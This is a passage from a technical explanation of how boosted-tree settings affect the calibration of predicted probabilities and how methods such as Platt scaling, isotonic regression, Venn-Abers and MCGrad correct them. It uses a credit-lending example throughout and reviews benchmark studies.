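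Moving a model to another place can have a similar effect. *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* reports an XGBoost model with a calibration slope of 1.01 and an intercept of −0.04 on internal validation data, both close to ideal. On external data the slope was 0.89 and the intercept −0.48, so only about 38 per cent of patients with a forecast of 0.50 would have a prolonged stay.

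Regular updates reduce calibration error over time but do not eliminate it. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained XGBoost on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. The average expected calibration error was 0.035 without updates. Correcting the forecasts each year with the previous year's outcomes lowered it to 0.026, and retraining each year on the previous three years lowered it to 0.025. Only retraining improved the ranking, raising the average AUC from 0.608 to 0.661. The yearly corrections also made the model's performance vary more from year to year than it did without updates. Both kinds of update assume that the lender knows how one year's loans turned out before forecasting the next year's. If loans run for several years, the most recent complete outcomes describe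 borrowers accepted several years ago.

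## How training length and tuning affect the calibration of boosted trees

The calibration of a boosted model depends on how many trees it contains, how deep they are, and the learning rate, which scales each tree's output. Stopping training too early leaves the forecasts too close to the base rate, while training too long or using trees that are too deep pushes them too close to 0 or 1.

### Forecasts near the base rate

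In a simple example, the lender's two groups of applicants have risks of 0.02 and 0.18, and the forecasts for both start at the base rate of 0.10. The lender has plenty of data, every tree splits on missed payments, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no leaf penalty. The last column gives the calibration slope, which is above 1 when forecasts are too moderate and below 1 when they are too extreme.

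| Rounds | Forecast, true risk 0.02 | Forecast, true risk 0.18 | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.153 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.177 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 1.0 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the lender would make the right decisions after a single round. But if it set interest rates from the ten-round forecasts, it would charge the safer group for about two and a half times its real risk.

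Once a raw score is close to its best value, each round closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, where η is the learning rate. After k rounds, a fraction (1 − η)^k of the gap remains, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of rounds needed.

De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, produced both kinds of failure with a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 simulated training cases. The outcome was a count instead of a yes-or-no event, but the slope has the same meaning. Cross-validation selected 1,600 trees with one split each, and this model had a slope close to 1 on new cases. With 200 such trees, the slope was above 1 and all the predictions lay between 0.1 and 0.3. With 5,000 trees of depth five, the slope was below 1. The data had five features, so dividing the 200 trees equally among them would give 40 trees per feature. After 40 rounds at this learning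 rate, 67 per cent of the gap remains.

### Forecasts near 0 and 1

In the lender's example, the forecasts settle at 0.02 and 0.18 because both leaves contain some borrowers who defaulted and some who repaid. If the trees isolate a single past borrower in a leaf, no other borrower's gradient offsets that borrower's, and the raw score keeps moving in the same direction.

If a past borrower with a default risk of 0.10 happened to default and is alone in a leaf of every tree, each boosting round raises that borrower's forecast. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no leaf penalty, the forecast rises from 0.10 to 0.71 after ten rounds and to more than 0.9999 after 100. With a leaf penalty of 1, it rises more slowly but still reaches 0.83 after 100 rounds and 0.99 after 1,000. A new applicant with the same features gets the same forecast. If the applicant's risk is 0.10, a forecast of 0.99 has an expected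 log loss of 4.15, compared with 0.325 for the correct forecast.

A training set is separable if some sum of the available trees gives every positive case a raw score above 0 and every negative case one below 0. Doubling these scores always lowers the training log loss, so the loss has no minimum and training pushes every forecast towards 0 or 1. Deep trees can separate most training sets, whereas sums of one-split trees often cannot. This problem arises even though log loss is proper, because a proper loss leads to the true probabilities only when the program minimises its average over the whole population.

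### AdaBoost and log loss in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared these two kinds of tree on eight yes-or-no problems, including ones from medical records, particle physics and letter recognition. They first used AdaBoost, which minimises exponential loss, and took the weighted share of trees that voted for the positive class as the forecast. As they added trees, the forecasts moved away from 0 and 1 and clustered on either side of the decision boundary. The reliability diagrams were S-shaped, with observed frequencies below the low forecasts and above the high ones.

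They then tried several remedies. The table gives the average test log loss for four ways of obtaining probabilities. The logistic correction inverts the minimiser of exponential loss, and Platt scaling fits a sigmoid to the forecasts on held-out cases.

| Method | One-split trees | Full trees |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, share of votes | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| AdaBoost, logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
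| Boosting trained on log loss | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| AdaBoost, Platt scaling | 0.464 | 0.380 |

These figures appear to use base-2 logarithms. On the particle physics problem, even the Platt-scaled full trees scored 0.79, which with natural logarithms would be worse than the 0.693 scored by a constant forecast of 0.5. Multiplying the figures by 0.693 makes them comparable with log losses that use natural logarithms.

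With one-split trees, training on log loss worked almost as well as correcting AdaBoost's forecasts. With full trees, it was slightly worse on average than using AdaBoost's uncorrected vote shares, and worse than Platt scaling on all eight problems. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain that the full trees quickly separated the training cases, after which log loss drove the forecasts towards 0 and 1. Stopping early did not prevent this, even though they tried between 2 and 2,048 rounds and reported the best models.

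The vote shares and the logistic correction err in opposite directions, although both start from the same kind of ensemble. A vote share is an average and, like a random forest's forecast, tends to stay away from 0 and 1. The logistic correction uses the sum of the votes without dividing by their total weight, and this sum can keep growing as trees are added, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Full trees still contained more useful information than one-split trees, since their average log loss after Platt scaling was 18 per cent lower. Two-level trees performed between the two, and the logistic correction was already less effective than Platt scaling for them.

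Current libraries train on log loss but restrict the trees much more. XGBoost's default settings limit trees to six levels of splits, multiply each tree's output by 0.3 and apply a leaf penalty of 1. They also require the Hessians in each leaf to add up to at least 1. Under log loss no case has a Hessian above 0.25, so a leaf must contain at least four cases. If every case in the leaf has a forecast of 0.01, the minimum is about 101. This requirement makes it hard to isolate a borrower whose forecast is already extreme. The failure of log loss with full trees in 2005 therefore doesn't show that log loss fails in these libraries.

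### Default settings in three libraries

Recent tests show that miscalibration is still common. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, compared CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost on 30 yes-or-no data sets with five test folds each, or 150 test sets in all. The forecasts came from an experiment by Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*. The comparison uses a statistic that David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986:

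Z = [sum of (y − p)(1 − 2p)] / √[sum of (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

The numerator of Z is the model's total Brier score minus the total expected if its forecasts are calibrated, which is the sum of p(1 − p). If the forecasts are calibrated, Z is close to 0 and falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 in only about 5 per cent of test sets.

| Library | Test sets with significant miscalibration | Median size of Z |
|---|---|---|
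| CatBoost | 40.0% | 1.57 |
| LightGBM | 80.7% | 5.15 |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 9.57 |

These percentages do not show how large the errors were, because Z grows with the size of the test set. For a given amount of miscalibration, its numerator grows in proportion to the number of cases, but its denominator grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. If a model forecasts 0.11 for everyone and the true risk is 0.10, Z averages −0.32 on 100 cases and −3.2 on 10,000. The data sets had roughly 500 to 50,000 cases, so the test sets had roughly 100 to 10,000. An error of one percentage point would usually be statistically significant in the largest test sets but not in the smallest.

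Z can also miss some errors completely. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.2 where the true risk is 0.15, and the other half are 0.8 where it is 0.75. Every forecast is 0.05 too high, but the two groups' contributions cancel and Z averages zero. Z therefore fails to detect that the average forecast is above the event rate, although Manokhin describes it as mainly a test of whether the two match. It is better at detecting forecasts that are too extreme at both ends, because the contributions of those errors add up.

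Sample size cannot explain the differences between the libraries, because all three were evaluated on the same test sets. The benefit of recalibration is also a better guide to the size of the errors. In Manokhin's results, a correction fitted on held-out cases lowered XGBoost's log loss by 11 to 13 per cent on average and LightGBM's by about 6 per cent, but raised CatBoost's by 2 per cent. The corrected models were trained on fewer cases, which may explain some of CatBoost's increase.

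However, the comparison reflects the libraries' settings as much as the libraries themselves. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran every model with its default settings and name the lack of tuning as a limitation. XGBoost's default learning rate is 0.3 and LightGBM's is 0.1, while CatBoost's is set automatically based on the data. Two boosting programs within scikit-learn also differed. Among the 21 models, the older program had an average rank of 7.4 by the size of Z and the newer one had an average rank of 12.0, where lower is better. By default, the older program grows trees with at most three levels of splits, and the newer one allows up to 31 leaves. They differ in other ways too, but the result fits the expectation that larger trees give more extreme forecasts.

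### A credit simulation with known probabilities

With more careful settings, XGBoost can be well calibrated without any correction. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records with known default probabilities and an overall default rate of 8.7 per cent. They trained XGBoost on 100,000 records with trees of depth four, a learning rate of 0.05, and a random 80 per cent of the rows for each tree. They held out a fifth of the training sample for early stopping. In five repetitions, the calibration slope on test data was between 1.00 and 1.02 before any correction.

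This does not contradict the 97 per cent figure, because the simulation used smaller trees, smaller steps and early stopping, and had more training data than most of the 30 data sets. It also measured the slope, and a large test set does not by itself move the slope away from 1.

A model with a slope near 1 can still make errors for individual borrowers. Recalibration changed little, and afterward the root-mean-square error in the log-odds was between 0.20 and 0.23. An error of that size turns a true risk of 0.10 into a forecast of about 0.08 or 0.12, which are on opposite sides of the lender's threshold. Among the riskiest tenth of borrowers, the root-mean-square error was between 0.33 and 0.40. Yet the model ranked borrowers almost as well as the true probabilities did, with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.869, compared with 0.865 to 0.870 for the true probabilities.

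Sudjianto and Burakov also used real data on home-equity credit lines, with about 3,800 training records in each of ten splits. The slope before correction ranged from 0.91 to 1.08, but each test set had only about 1,400 records, so chance alone could produce much of this spread. In the simulation, they also gave LightGBM and CatBoost the same depth, learning rate and stopping rule, and all three libraries then had nearly the same AUC. In Manokhin's comparison of default settings, CatBoost had the highest AUC of the three on 24 of the 30 data sets.

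### Early stopping

Early stopping uses held-out validation data to set the number of trees. After each round, the program computes the log loss on the validation data, and it keeps the model from the round with the lowest loss. To save time, it usually ends training when the loss has not improved for a set number of rounds.

Validation log loss can show whether a boosted model has had too few or too many rounds. It falls while extra rounds move overly moderate forecasts towards the true risks, and it rises when the forecasts become too extreme. Training log loss usually keeps falling in both phases, so it doesn't show when training has gone on too long.

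The lowest validation loss is a slightly optimistic estimate of performance, because the chosen round did well on the validation cases partly by chance. A lender therefore still needs separate test data. Early stopping also cannot make up for poor settings. If the learning rate is high and the trees are deep, the forecasts may become too extreme before the model has learned the weaker patterns in the data, and then even the best round gives poor forecasts.

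### Stopping on refinement error

Berta and colleagues argue that using log loss to decide when to stop training is a compromise even with good settings, because calibration error and refinement error can be lowest at different rounds. The table gives invented figures for a model whose later trees help separate good borrowers from bad but also make the forecasts too extreme.

| Rounds | Calibration error | Refinement error | Log loss |
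|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.292 | 0.298 |
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.286 | 0.302 |

Log loss is lowest after 200 rounds, at 0.298, and perfect recalibration would reduce it to 0.292. After 400 rounds, perfect recalibration would bring it to 0.286. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the round with the lowest refinement error and then removing the calibration error. This only makes sense if the model will be recalibrated, because otherwise log loss is higher with 400 trees than with 200.

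They also analyse a linear model of two classes with normally distributed features. The direction of the weight vector determines the refinement error, while the calibration error also depends on its length. Lengthening the vector makes every forecast more extreme but doesn't change the ranking of cases. They show that in logistic regression the two errors can be lowest at different regularisation strengths, so the conflict between them does not depend on trees or neural networks.

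In practice they estimate refinement error with temperature scaling, which multiplies all the log-odds by a single number chosen to minimise the validation log loss. The loss that remains is the estimate. The method has only one parameter, and in their tests, fitting and measuring it on the same validation cases worked as well as a cross-validated version that needs more computation. But temperature scaling can only make forecasts uniformly more or less extreme, so the estimate also includes any other miscalibration. They suggest isotonic regression as an option for yes-or-no outcomes. It can fit any increasing curve but has a greater risk of overfitting.

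They tested the approach on 196 tabular data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 cases, using XGBoost and two neural networks. For XGBoost, they tried 30 random combinations of settings on each split, with depths from 1 to 11 and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.7, and trained each for 1,000 rounds. They then used the same criterion to choose both the settings and the round. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing by refinement error usually gave a lower test log loss than choosing by log loss, even though they applied temperature scaling afterwards in both cases. Because the criterion also chose the settings, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from stopping at a different round.

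On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to favour either method. The advantage of using refinement error became apparent only at about 10,000 cases, with about 1,600 in the validation set. Above that size, the largest losses from using it were much smaller than the largest gains. The best round by log loss also came earlier, on average, than the best round by any other criterion tested, as one would expect if calibration starts to deteriorate while the trees are still learning to distinguish between cases.

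### Choosing models by accuracy or ranking

Many analysts choose settings by accuracy, which depends only on whether each forecast is above or below one half, or by AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts.

For the lender's two groups, accuracy is 90 per cent and AUC is 0.72 after every round from the first to the hundredth. A program that breaks ties by keeping the earliest round would keep only one tree, with forecasts of 0.092 and 0.108. On richer data, later trees may keep slightly improving the ranking long after the forecasts have become too extreme. Choosing the number of rounds by ranking can therefore result in too few trees or too many.

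Berta and colleagues found that models chosen by validation accuracy often had a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. Accuracy discards most of the information in the forecasts and is also noisy. With 1,600 validation cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, its standard error is 0.75 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. On average, choosing by refinement error gave better test accuracy than choosing by log loss, and on some data sets it gave better test accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy.

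Tuning can improve a model's probabilities with little loss in ranking performance. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) compares two ways of tuning XGBoost and random forests on simulated data. One picks the settings with the best AUC, and the other picks those that bring the distribution of forecasts closest to the distribution of true probabilities. The second method lowered AUC by at most 0.01, and its benefits were larger for forests than for XGBoost. However, a lender does not know the distribution of true probabilities. Matching it also does not ensure that individual forecasts are accurate, because swapping the forecasts of a safe applicant and a risky one would leave the distribution unchanged.

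The effect of tuning for AUC on calibration also varies with the type of model. In *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024), tuning for AUC made classification forests less well calibrated on test data, but it appeared to improve the calibration of regression forests, which treat the outcome as a number. A lender can avoid relying on this effect by tuning on validation log loss, which requires only the recorded outcomes.

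## Correcting predicted probabilities after training

Tuning on validation log loss may still leave some calibration error, and a lender can often remove part of it without retraining the model. Recalibration fits a function g that maps each forecast to a better one, by minimising a proper loss (usually log loss) on held-out cases:

average of loss(g(p), y) over the held-out cases

Correcting a model's probabilities after training is a second, much smaller training problem whose only feature is the first model's forecast p. The correction must be fitted to cases the first model was not trained on, because an overconfident model's forecasts for its training cases can look accurate or even too cautious.

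By the relabelling theorem, the best g replaces each forecast with the frequency of positives among the cases that share it. A lender must estimate those frequencies from limited data, since most past loans go into training the model. With 1,000 held-out loans and a default rate of 0.10, the standard error is about 0.01 for the overall rate but 0.03 for the rate among 100 loans with similar forecasts. The common methods therefore restrict g, some more than others. In the table, F is the log-odds of the original forecast.

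| Method | Recalibrated forecast | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(aF) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(aF + b) | 2 |
| Quadratic scaling | sigmoid(cF² + aF + b) | 3 |
| Beta calibration | sigmoid(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | Any function of p that never falls | Up to one per case |
| Venn-Abers | Two isotonic fits for each new case, combined | Up to one per case |

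### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling only multiplies the log-odds by a constant, so it leaves a forecast of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can raise or lower all the forecasts together.

The forecaster who halved the lender's risks gave 0.01 and 0.09 to two equally large groups with true risks of 0.02 and 0.18. With plenty of data, Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by 1.04 and adds 0.89, which gives exactly 0.02 and 0.18. Temperature scaling can only multiply the log-odds, and the best multiplier, 0.735, gives 0.033 and 0.154. Either correction restores the lender's profit, because the two groups are again on opposite sides of 0.10. But a lender who set interest rates from the temperature-scaled forecasts would overcharge the safer group.

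Extra weight on defaults adds a constant to the log-odds, which Platt scaling can also remove. Temperature scaling only multiplies the log-odds by a positive number, so it cannot remove the constant or move a forecast of 0.66 below 0.5.

John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. Before fitting, he replaced each outcome of 1 with (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and each 0 with 1/(N₀ + 2), where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives (Leathart, Frank and colleagues, 2018, *Probability Calibration Trees*). For 100 defaults and 900 repaid loans, these targets are 0.990 and 0.001. Without the adjustment, the multiplier a would grow towards infinity if every defaulter in a small held-out set had a higher forecast than every other borrower.

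Some software applies the sigmoid to ap + b instead of aF + b. No choice of a and b then leaves every probability unchanged, so this version distorts forecasts that are already good. For example, if a and b are set to keep 0.02 and 0.18 the same, 0.10 becomes 0.063 and 0.50 becomes 0.96. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues tested both versions on 832 combinations of a model and a data set. Using the log-odds F lowered the Brier score by 0.0030 on average, while using the probability p lowered it by 0.0016.

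### Quadratic scaling and beta calibration

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that Platt scaling has the right form if the raw scores of positives and negatives are normally distributed with the same variance. By Bayes' theorem, the true log-odds are then a linear function of the raw score, F. Suppose the raw scores have a mean of −1 among defaulters and −3 among other borrowers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a base rate of 0.10. The true log-odds are 2F + 1.80, so a forecast of 0.27 should become 0.45 and one of 0.05 should become 0.0165. The log-odds can also be linear when the scores are not normally distributed.

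If the variances differ, the true log-odds also contain a term in F², which quadratic scaling can fit. The corrected risk may then not always increase with the raw score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 among the defaulters in the example, the true risk rises as the raw score falls below −4.6, so the correction changes the ranking of the safest-looking applicants.

Beta calibration treats the forecasts within each class as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. It has three parameters, a, b and c, of which a mainly controls low forecasts and b high ones. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a forecast of 0.05 barely changes, but one of 0.95 falls to 0.81. If a and b are equal, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling. A lender with hardly any forecasts above 0.3 has little data for estimating b.

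Berta and colleagues compared these corrections for seven types of model on 104 data sets with three test folds each, for a total of 2,184 experiments. Quadratic scaling lowered log loss by 0.018 on average, Platt scaling by 0.015 and temperature scaling by 0.014. A version of temperature scaling that also slightly smoothed the forecasts lowered it by 0.017, so implementation details mattered about as much as the extra parameters. The three methods performed similarly with few held-out cases, and quadratic scaling did better than the other two as the number grew.

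### Isotonic regression by hand

Isotonic regression assumes only that higher forecasts should not get lower probabilities. Among all functions that meet this condition, it finds the one with the lowest Brier score on the held-out cases. Its algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case's outcome as its estimate. Whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm pools the cases behind the two estimates and gives them all their average outcome.

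| Forecast | Outcome | After one pooling | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second case has a higher estimate than the third, so the algorithm averages them to 0.50. That is still above the fourth case's estimate of 0, so the algorithm averages all three to 0.33. On these five cases, the Brier score falls from 0.22 to 0.13.

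In the same five cases, isotonic regression gives the predictions 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 the same estimate, which discards their ranking. It also predicts exactly 0 for cases scored below the lowest positive and exactly 1 for cases scored above the highest negative, so a single wrong prediction of 0 or 1 makes the log loss infinite. In the 2,184 experiments, it lowered the average Brier score by 0.0025, about as much as Platt scaling, but raised the average log loss by 0.091.

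Centred isotonic regression addresses the first weakness. It assigns each group's frequency to the group's average forecast and draws straight lines between these points. In the example, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 become 0.11, 0.33 and 0.50. Forecasts at the two ends still become 0 and 1.

### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors avoid forecasts of 0 and 1 by allowing for both possible outcomes of the new case. The method adds the new case to the held-out set as a negative, runs isotonic regression and records the new case's estimate, p₀. It then repeats the fit with the new case as a positive and records p₁. The final forecast is

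p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

Suppose a new applicant has a forecast of 0.04, just below the five cases in the table. If the applicant is added as a negative, p₀ = 0. If the applicant is added as a positive, they join a group with the first four cases, and two of the group's five members are positive, so p₁ = 0.40. The final forecast p is 0.40/1.40, or 0.29, whereas isotonic regression alone would give 0. The formula makes the extra log loss of p the same whether the applicant defaults or repays, measured relative to p₁ in the first case and p₀ in the second. With thousands of held-out cases, p₀ and p₁ are usually close together, and the result is close to ordinary isotonic regression.

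If the new case comes from the same population as the held-out cases, then whichever of p₀ and p₁ matches the eventual outcome is calibrated. This is weaker than the guarantee Manokhin and Grønhaug state, which is that the interval from p₀ to p₁ contains the true probability. Suppose that a quarter of the applicants with a certain forecast have a true risk of 0.4 and the rest have a true risk of 0.8. As the held-out set grows, both ends of the interval approach the average of 0.7, so the interval eventually contains neither true risk.

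### Twenty-one classifiers and five corrections

The comparison of default settings in the previous section used forecasts from a larger experiment, in which Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five corrections to 21 types of classifier. Before any correction, the foundation model TabICL had the best average rank by log loss, at 2.52 out of 21. CatBoost came second at 3.79, followed closely by the foundation model TabPFN and the explainable boosting machine, a boosted model designed to be easy to interpret. The next model ranked more than two places lower. TabICL and CatBoost were also first and second by Brier score, but the two foundation models were almost always the slowest at making predictions.

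The table gives the average change in log loss and the share of comparisons in which each correction lowered it.

| Correction | Average change in log loss | Share improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% |

Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log loss but lowered the Brier score by 3.7 per cent. The fifth method, Pearsonify, is a package for putting intervals around predicted probabilities, and it made both scores worse. Venn-Abers had fewer very bad results than beta calibration, but it increased computing time for predictions by 140 per cent on average.

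Much of the large average improvement comes from weak classifiers. Platt scaling helped in only half the comparisons yet lowered average log loss by almost a tenth, so it must have helped much more in those cases than it hurt in the others. Nearest-neighbour models, for instance, can give the true outcome a probability of 0, and almost any smooth correction then improves their log loss enormously. Correction also helped XGBoost and LightGBM, but the uncorrected versions of TabICL, CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine ranked ahead of all their corrected versions.

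As Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge, each corrected model in these comparisons had also learned from fewer cases than its uncorrected counterpart, because the held-out cases came from the training data. With every method, the AUC fell more often than it rose. The smaller training set is the most likely cause, since Platt scaling and beta calibration normally preserve the order of the forecasts and so cannot change the AUC by themselves. CatBoost's losses therefore don't show that correcting an already trained CatBoost model is harmful.

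Cross-fitting lets a lender fit the correction without holding data back from the final model. The lender trains five models, each on all but a different fifth of the data, and collects each model's forecasts for the fifth left out. It fits the correction to these pooled forecasts and applies it to a final model trained on all the data. Leathart and colleagues used this procedure in their experiments. The final model has more training data than the five temporary ones, so its forecasts may need a slightly different correction.

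### Nearly 2,000 experiments on finished models

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues removed the confound by keeping each model fixed. They took stored forecasts from nearly 2,000 combinations of a model and a data set, fitted each correction on validation forecasts, and measured how much it lowered a proper score on test forecasts:

improvement = test loss before correction − test loss after correction

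This measure also penalises a correction that discards information, such as replacing every forecast with the base rate.

The table gives average improvements for two groups of experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, so positive numbers are better. The first group tested older models on 104 data sets: logistic regression, two kinds of forest, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and two neural networks. The second tested 11 newer foundation models and neural networks on 30 data sets.

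| Correction | Brier score, older models | Brier score, newer models | Log loss, older models | ECE, older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | −0.162 | 0.011 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 | 0.0016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
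| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 | 0.0014 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 | 0.0015 | −0.162 | 0.018 |
| Ten bins of equal size | −0.0044 | −0.0030 | −0.125 | 0.024 |

The gains for the older models are small, and even the largest average improvement in Brier score has a 95 per cent interval that includes zero. Berta and colleagues also counted how often each method beat the others. On the older models, the best methods won about 60 per cent of their comparisons, and uncorrected forecasts won about half. On the newer models, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and a smooth-curve method won more than 70 per cent.

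A small improvement in the Brier score can be worth a lot of money. Halving the lender's predicted risks raised the score by only 0.0041 but cost 400,000 pounds.

ECE can be a misleading way to choose a correction. The last row of the table shows the result of sorting the forecasts into ten bins and replacing each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. Of the 19 corrections tested, this one improved ECE the most but had the worst Brier score. It gives all applicants in a bin the same probability, even if their original forecasts differed, and ECE does not measure the lost information. Smooth corrections reduced ECE by less but improved the forecasts overall.

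How the software handles forecasts of 0 affects how much worse the isotonic methods do on log loss, but they do worse regardless. A lender who cares about rare defaults among apparently safe borrowers has good reason to prefer beta calibration or Venn-Abers.

For each model in these yes-or-no experiments, Berta and colleagues used the settings with the highest validation AUC, a metric that ignores calibration. A lender who tunes on log loss may therefore gain less from recalibration than these averages suggest. However, *Structured Matrix Scaling* reports that the older models that used early stopping stopped on validation log loss, which would already have limited their overconfidence.

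With more than two outcomes, corrections have more parameters and overfit more easily. Matrix scaling lets the corrected log-odds of each class depend on the forecasts for all the others, which takes 12 parameters for three outcomes and 110 for ten. In 1,365 experiments with several classes, Berta and colleagues found that a plain version of matrix scaling raised the average log loss by 0.064. When they added penalties that grow with the number of classes and shrink as the amount of data increases, matrix scaling lowered the loss by 0.021, while temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015.

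### Boosted trees as a correction

Since recalibration is a prediction problem, a lender could use boosted trees to solve it. Berta and colleagues tried this with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, limiting the trees to three levels and using cross-validation to decide when to stop training. On the older models, XGBoost improved the Brier score by only 0.0006 and LightGBM by only 0.0016. CatBoost improved it by 0.0030, the same as Platt scaling, but usually did worse than the specialised methods in direct comparisons.

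The likely reason is that trees approximate a curve with steps and can easily fit the noise in a small held-out set. In a further test on the older models, limiting tree depth to three improved a default CatBoost correction, as did requiring that the corrected probability never fall as the forecast rose. Using both restrictions worked best.

### Groups with different errors

All the corrections so far give the same new probability to everyone with the same forecast, so they can't fix a model that is right on average but wrong about particular groups.

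Suppose the lender's model gives 1,000 applicants a default probability of 0.09, and 9 per cent of them default. The 750 employees among them have a risk of 0.07, and the 250 self-employed applicants have a risk of 0.15. The forecast is calibrated, so the lender accepts everyone and makes 100,000 pounds, earning 225,000 pounds on the employees and losing 125,000 on the self-employed.

Leathart and colleagues proposed a calibration tree, which splits on the original features and fits a separate Platt scaling in each leaf. On 32 data sets, it gave a lower average squared error than a single Platt scaling or isotonic regression for several types of model, including boosted trees.

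Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the average difference between outcome and forecast to be zero for every group and every range of forecasts, even when groups overlap, as the self-employed and people under 30 do. Real models only approximate this, and small groups show large differences by chance.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, allow for chance by comparing each group's error with its expected noise. They sort the group's cases by forecast and find the unbroken run of cases in which the differences between outcome and forecast add up to the largest total, ignoring the sign. They then divide that total by

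√(sum of p(1 − p) over the group)

which is the standard deviation of the group's total difference if the forecasts are calibrated. The multicalibration error is based on the largest ratio in any group. For the 250 self-employed applicants, 37.5 defaults occur where the forecasts imply 22.5, a difference of 15. The standard deviation is 4.5, so the ratio is at least 3.3. In a large calibrated group it would average about 1.6. With only 25 such applicants, the same difference in risk would give a ratio of about 1.0 for the group as a whole, which chance could easily explain.

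### How MCGrad works

Earlier multicalibration methods generally required users to list the groups in advance. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method developed at Meta that searches for them with boosted trees. It starts from the raw scores of an existing model and repeats four steps:

1. Add the current forecast to the features.
2. Train boosted trees on log loss, starting from the current raw scores.
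3. Add the trees' output to the raw scores, and multiply the sum by the single number that gives the lowest log loss.
4. Compute the log loss on validation data, and stop when it no longer falls.

The method then reruns the chosen number of rounds on all the data. If the first round does not lower the validation loss, the method returns the original model.

Because the forecast is one of the features, a tree can single out, for example, self-employed applicants with forecasts between 0.08 and 0.10. Correcting their forecasts may create a new error among the applicants whose forecasts they now share, so the method needs several rounds. Tax and colleagues prove that if another round would leave the forecasts unchanged, the model is multicalibrated on the training data for all groups that the trees can represent.

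The multiplication in step 3 is temperature scaling. Small learning rates leave the raw scores slightly too moderate. Multiplying them all by one number corrects this directly, whereas trees need many splits to approximate the same stretch.

Splitting on the forecast also risks overfitting. The training data may contain no positives among the lowest forecasts, and a leaf containing only those cases would push their probabilities towards 0. MCGrad therefore requires the Hessians in each leaf to add up to at least 20, which takes about 220 cases at a forecast of 0.10 and about 2,000 at 0.01.

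### MCGrad on public data and at Meta

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases. Starting from a logistic regression, MCGrad lowered the multicalibration error by 56 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for isotonic regression and 12 per cent for the method of Jin and colleagues, which needs a list of groups. On the listed groups alone, Jin and colleagues' method lowered the error nearly as much as MCGrad did (51 per cent against 54). Isotonic regression did slightly better than MCGrad on overall calibration.

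MCGrad also lowered log loss by about 10 per cent, but much of that gain may have little to do with calibration. Logistic regression misses interactions that trees can find, and on one data set MCGrad ran for 35 rounds of up to 94 trees each, which amounts to adding a large boosted model to a simple one. The comparison did not include boosted trees trained from scratch, which might have achieved much of the same improvement.

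Tests on Meta's own systems are more informative for someone who already uses boosted trees. On one platform, the researchers compared 27 models in active use, all boosted trees with Platt scaling, with MCGrad-corrected versions on live traffic. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27. Exact Brier scores are available for three of these models, and MCGrad lowered them by 0.5, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent.

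On a second platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 89 per cent of 120 models and ECE for 86 per cent. The median reduction was more than half for ECE but only 1.4 per cent for log loss. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80 per cent, and the median reduction was 0.9 per cent. The worst tenth of models in that round had log losses at least 1.75 per cent higher than before. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures from the first round and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations.

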